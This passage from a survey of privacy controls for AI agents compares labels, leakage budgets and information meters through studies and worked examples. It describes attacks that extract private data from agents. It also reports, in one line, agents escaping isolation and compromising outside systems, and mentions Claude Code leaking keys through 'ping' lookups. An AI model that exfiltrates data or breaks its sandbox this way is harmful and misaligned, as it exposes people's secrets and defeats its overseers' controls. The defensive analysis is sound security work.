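*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) measures how well labels protect private records when another person tries to extract them through ordinary requests. Its system, FlowSeal, intercepts every message and document edit. If the agent has read a protected record and the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the record with the proposed output and decides whether to block it.

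The paper describes three attacks. In the first, the attacker asks the agent to fill in its section of a shared document. In the second, the attacker lists true and false records and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but ten keep-or-delete decisions can reveal up to 10 bits. In the third, the attacker sends the request by email and collects the answer from a shared page.

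The table compares FlowSeal with two sets of privacy instructions in the agent's prompt. The first three rows show the share of private items that leaked.

| Test | Basic consent rules | Stricter consent and identity rules | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 31.8% | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false records | 54.7% | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9% | 44.7% | 72.4% |

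(For the stricter rules against the third attack, the paper's text gives 38.5% instead of the 43.8% in its table.)

This is good evidence for enforcing privacy outside the agent's own model. However, the formal guarantee depends on the checking model, because Shim and colleagues prove that protected data cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless that model wrongly approves it. When they replaced the model with a rule that blocked every doubtful message, the shared-document attack leaked 1.3% of items, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. A rule that approved every doubtful message allowed 79.4% of harmless tasks and leaked 24.9% of items. FlowSeal's useful results therefore depend on a model's judgement of what each message reveals.

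Small error rates can add up over repeated attempts. The deletion attack succeeded in 2.4% of runs. An attacker who made 30 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts may not be independent, since some records may be much easier to extract than others. Shim and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless.

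### The case for a budget

A leakage budget lets answers depend on private data but limits the total leakage over many exchanges. The system does not have to recognise what each message means, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting a fact into harmless-looking pieces, as long as every piece counts towards the same total. ADLER's ledger, described in the previous section, applies this idea to a single user and a cloud model.

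*GIF* (2026) tests a compromise in which a system labels the tokens in a conversation, estimates how much the confidential ones influence the agent's output, and can block an output if the estimate exceeds a threshold. But a threshold for each output does not limit total leakage across outputs, and a leakage budget based on these estimates is valid only if the estimates are never too low.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, propose a way to combine labels with a running total. L3M is a system from Amazon for running groups of agents. The current version controls which files and networks each agent can use. An appendix describes an information meter that Eisenach and colleagues have not yet implemented:

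1. Each source of data has a label, such as "payroll".
2. When an agent reads payroll data, the meter adds the number of bytes to the agent's incoming payroll total.
3. When the agent later sends a message, the meter adds the message's full encoded length to the outgoing total for every label the agent has acquired. Any part of the message could encode any of that data.
4. The recipient acquires the sender's labels, so the meter continues to track the information as it passes between agents.

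For each label, the bound is

leakage ≤ the smaller of total bytes in and total bytes out.

This follows from the data-processing inequality, since an agent cannot reveal more about its private data than it has read or sent. For example, an agent that reads 64 bytes of private data and sends two 50-byte messages can leak at most 64 bytes, the smaller of the 64 bytes read and the 100 bytes sent.

An agent can use less of its leakage budget by sending a choice from a list instead of free text. For example, a private agent with no network access could ask a public agent for a list of 256 options and reply with the number of its choice. That reply can carry at most 8 bits, however much private data the first agent has read. The public agent must already understand the options, and any private data in the original request counts separately.

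A fixed cap on length can also guarantee more than a bound on mutual information. Suppose that no message is the beginning of another and that timing reveals nothing. With a total cap of L bits, the private agent can produce at most 2ᴸ different message sequences in response to any given replies. The min-capacity is therefore at most L bits, so the cap limits how much the messages can improve an adversary's chance of guessing any fact.

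### Objections to budgets

**Limiting a message's length limits leakage only loosely.** The Qwen2.5 models that Yuan and colleagues used have a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, so a freely chosen token can carry log₂ 151,665 ≈ 17.2 bits. An agent can therefore send an entire 128-bit key in eight tokens, which even a cap of one short sentence would allow.

Ordinary text usually carries much less information than this maximum. Even without a cap, ADLER counted an average of at most 72 nats (104 bits) against the leakage budget for each worked answer, which is the capacity of about six tokens. L3M can use any lossless encoding, so a designer could choose one that gives predictable text a short code. The cap could then be lower for the same ordinary messages, but a malicious agent could still use all of it to send part of a key.

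**Short secrets need budgets close to zero.** A single token can carry a four-digit PIN (13.3 bits), and one bit can reveal whether someone has a disease. L3M's incoming total does not solve this, because an agent that has read a 16-byte key may leak all 16 bytes.

As with the timing attacks discussed earlier, a leakage budget that would expose a PIN can be safe for a long random key that an attacker can only guess. A designer should therefore set the budget according to the smallest secret it must protect. If that secret is a PIN or a diagnosis, the budget can allow almost no leakage.

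A leakage budget counted in bits doesn't track which fact was disclosed or who received it. Revealing a blood group may use more of the budget than revealing an HIV diagnosis, and telling a doctor uses as much as telling an employer. Gain functions can give some facts more weight, and min-capacity limits the proportional gain for any non-negative weighting. L3M can also keep separate totals for different kinds of data. None of these methods determines who should receive a fact, so the system still needs reader labels or a similar rule.

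**Separate agents need a shared ledger.** Capping each agent's leakage does not cap the total, as in the earlier example of five organisations. Labels are easier to manage across agents because each value carries its own list of permitted readers. But they do not prevent a reader from combining permitted facts, as in the earlier example of John's purchases and insurance claims.

If one organisation controls all the agents, it can send every outgoing message through a single gateway and keep the ledger there. The result on network cuts then limits what anyone beyond the gateway can learn. Two companies with copies of the same data would still need to agree on a shared total.

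### Finding every channel

Labels and budgets both fail if private data can leave by a route the system does not monitor. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (March 2026), Huang, Wu and colleagues compared several routes. They asked agents built on five models to reveal private data and recorded how often the attempts succeeded. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results among the models.

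| Where the private data could appear | Some of the data leaked | All the data selected for the task leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Output based on the agent's memory | 100% | 100% |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Information sent to a tool | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the user | 37–100% | 36–100% |

When the researchers removed explicit requests for private data from the tool tests, at most 6.7% of attempts leaked any data. The tests were small and controlled, and the retrieval and tool systems each had only five private items, so the figures are a poor guide to leakage rates in real products. They do show that checking only one kind of output can miss serious leaks.

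Searching for exact copies of private data can also miss leaks. Huang and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand and found that 100 revealed useful private information. Exact matching missed 12 of those 100. The researchers recommend listing everything an attacker can observe and testing each channel separately.

Some channels can leak information without using text. FIDES does not cover timing or the length of network packets, and FlowSeal does not cover traffic analysis. Eisenach and colleagues say their bound for two agents holds only if the timing and number of messages are either counted or ruled out. For example, an agent that can send a one-byte message at any of 1,000 distinguishable times can convey about 10 bits through its timing, in addition to the 8 bits in the message.

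L3M's proposed meter would treat data from an unrecognised source as private, which is a sensible default. But it can only count traffic that passes through L3M. Labels and ledgers cannot control a connection that bypasses the program enforcing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got around their isolation through shared infrastructure during internal evaluations, and how they compromised systems at Hugging Face.

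A budget has an advantage over a strict boundary for channels that a designer knows about but cannot close. If an agent's replies can arrive at only two distinguishable times, the designer can add 1 bit to the ledger for each reply. To enforce a strict boundary, the designer would have to make the timing independent of the secret.

### A signing key

Suppose an agent publishes software updates, and each update must be digitally signed with a private key. Anyone who obtains the key can sign malicious software. The agent never needs to see the key, because a small separate program can hold it and return only signatures.

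An absolute boundary is best for secrets such as API keys. A leakage budget of a few tokens could let a whole key escape, and a larger budget would not make the agent more useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which Claude Code, a programming agent, could read such secrets and send them out through the apparently harmless network command "ping". The attacker hid the data in the web address that the command looked up. A 128-bit key takes only 32 hexadecimal characters, so it could fit in one lookup.

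The boundary still needs an exception for signatures, which depend on the private key. A budget in bits is a poor way to judge that exception. The public key used to check signatures already determines the private key, so publishing it would count as a complete leak. Publishing the public key is safe in practice because working out the private key from it would take far too much computation. The designer should therefore rely on the security of the signature scheme and restrict which updates the separate program will sign.

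### A medical summary

Suppose a patient's agent writes a summary for a knee surgeon. The surgeon needs the history of the injury, current medicines and allergies, but not the notes from the patient's psychiatrist. Requiring noninterference for the whole record would make the summary useless.

Labels on fields and readers suit this case. The system can remove the psychiatric notes before the model reads the record, and the patient can approve the remaining fields for this surgeon. Other fields may still reveal the same information, for example if the medicines include a treatment for bipolar disorder. A clinician may therefore need to decide whether the surgeon should see that field.

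A length-based budget adds little protection, because a 300-token summary could carry more than 5,000 bits and a single bit could reveal whether the patient has seen a psychiatrist. A cap low enough to protect that fact would leave almost no room for the summary.

Strict controls can also block information that the patient wants to share. In a FlowSeal test where the data owner would consent if asked, the agent disclosed the requested records only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61–67% for agents with consent rules in their prompts. Shim and colleagues attribute the difference to FlowSeal's agent asking for consent less often. For routine referrals, the patient could approve the recipient and fields in advance.

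### A long negotiation

Two companies' agents negotiate the price of a machine. The seller's agent knows the lowest price its company will accept, which the buyer considers equally likely to be any of 1,000 values. Every useful reply from the seller depends on that price, so strict noninterference would make negotiation impossible. Approving each reply as an exception would allow the negotiation but would not limit how much the buyer learns in total.

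A budget works better here if the agents can send only a few kinds of message. Suppose the buyer makes up to 20 binding offers, and the seller's agent can only refuse or accept, which ends the negotiation. There are 21 possible outcomes, so the seller reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. The buyer's chance of guessing the lowest acceptable price rises from 0.1% to at most 2.1%. Counting 1 bit for every reply would give a much looser bound of 20 bits.

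The limit depends on ending the exchange after an acceptance. If the buyer could ask whether the seller would accept a given price, without committing to buy, ten questions would be enough to find the exact price by repeatedly halving the range. With free text, a single token could reveal the price, since it can carry more than the 10 bits needed to identify it.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* suggests that limiting the number of turns is not enough to prevent disclosure. In 970 scripted interactions between agents, the share that had disclosed a protected value rose from 2% after the first turn to 32% after the twentieth. About 60% of the first disclosures occurred between the first and third turns, so the rate would still have been about 21% if the interactions had stopped after the third. Turns that asked for confirmation led to disclosure 25.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7%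 for other kinds of turn. Restricting what the other agent can ask may therefore help more than shortening the conversation.

The seller should also not give the negotiating agent access to unrelated secrets, such as its customer list and other buyers' offers. The seller's ledger should cover every negotiation with the same buyer until the lowest acceptable price changes, because resetting the budget after each meeting would let the buyer learn a little more every time.
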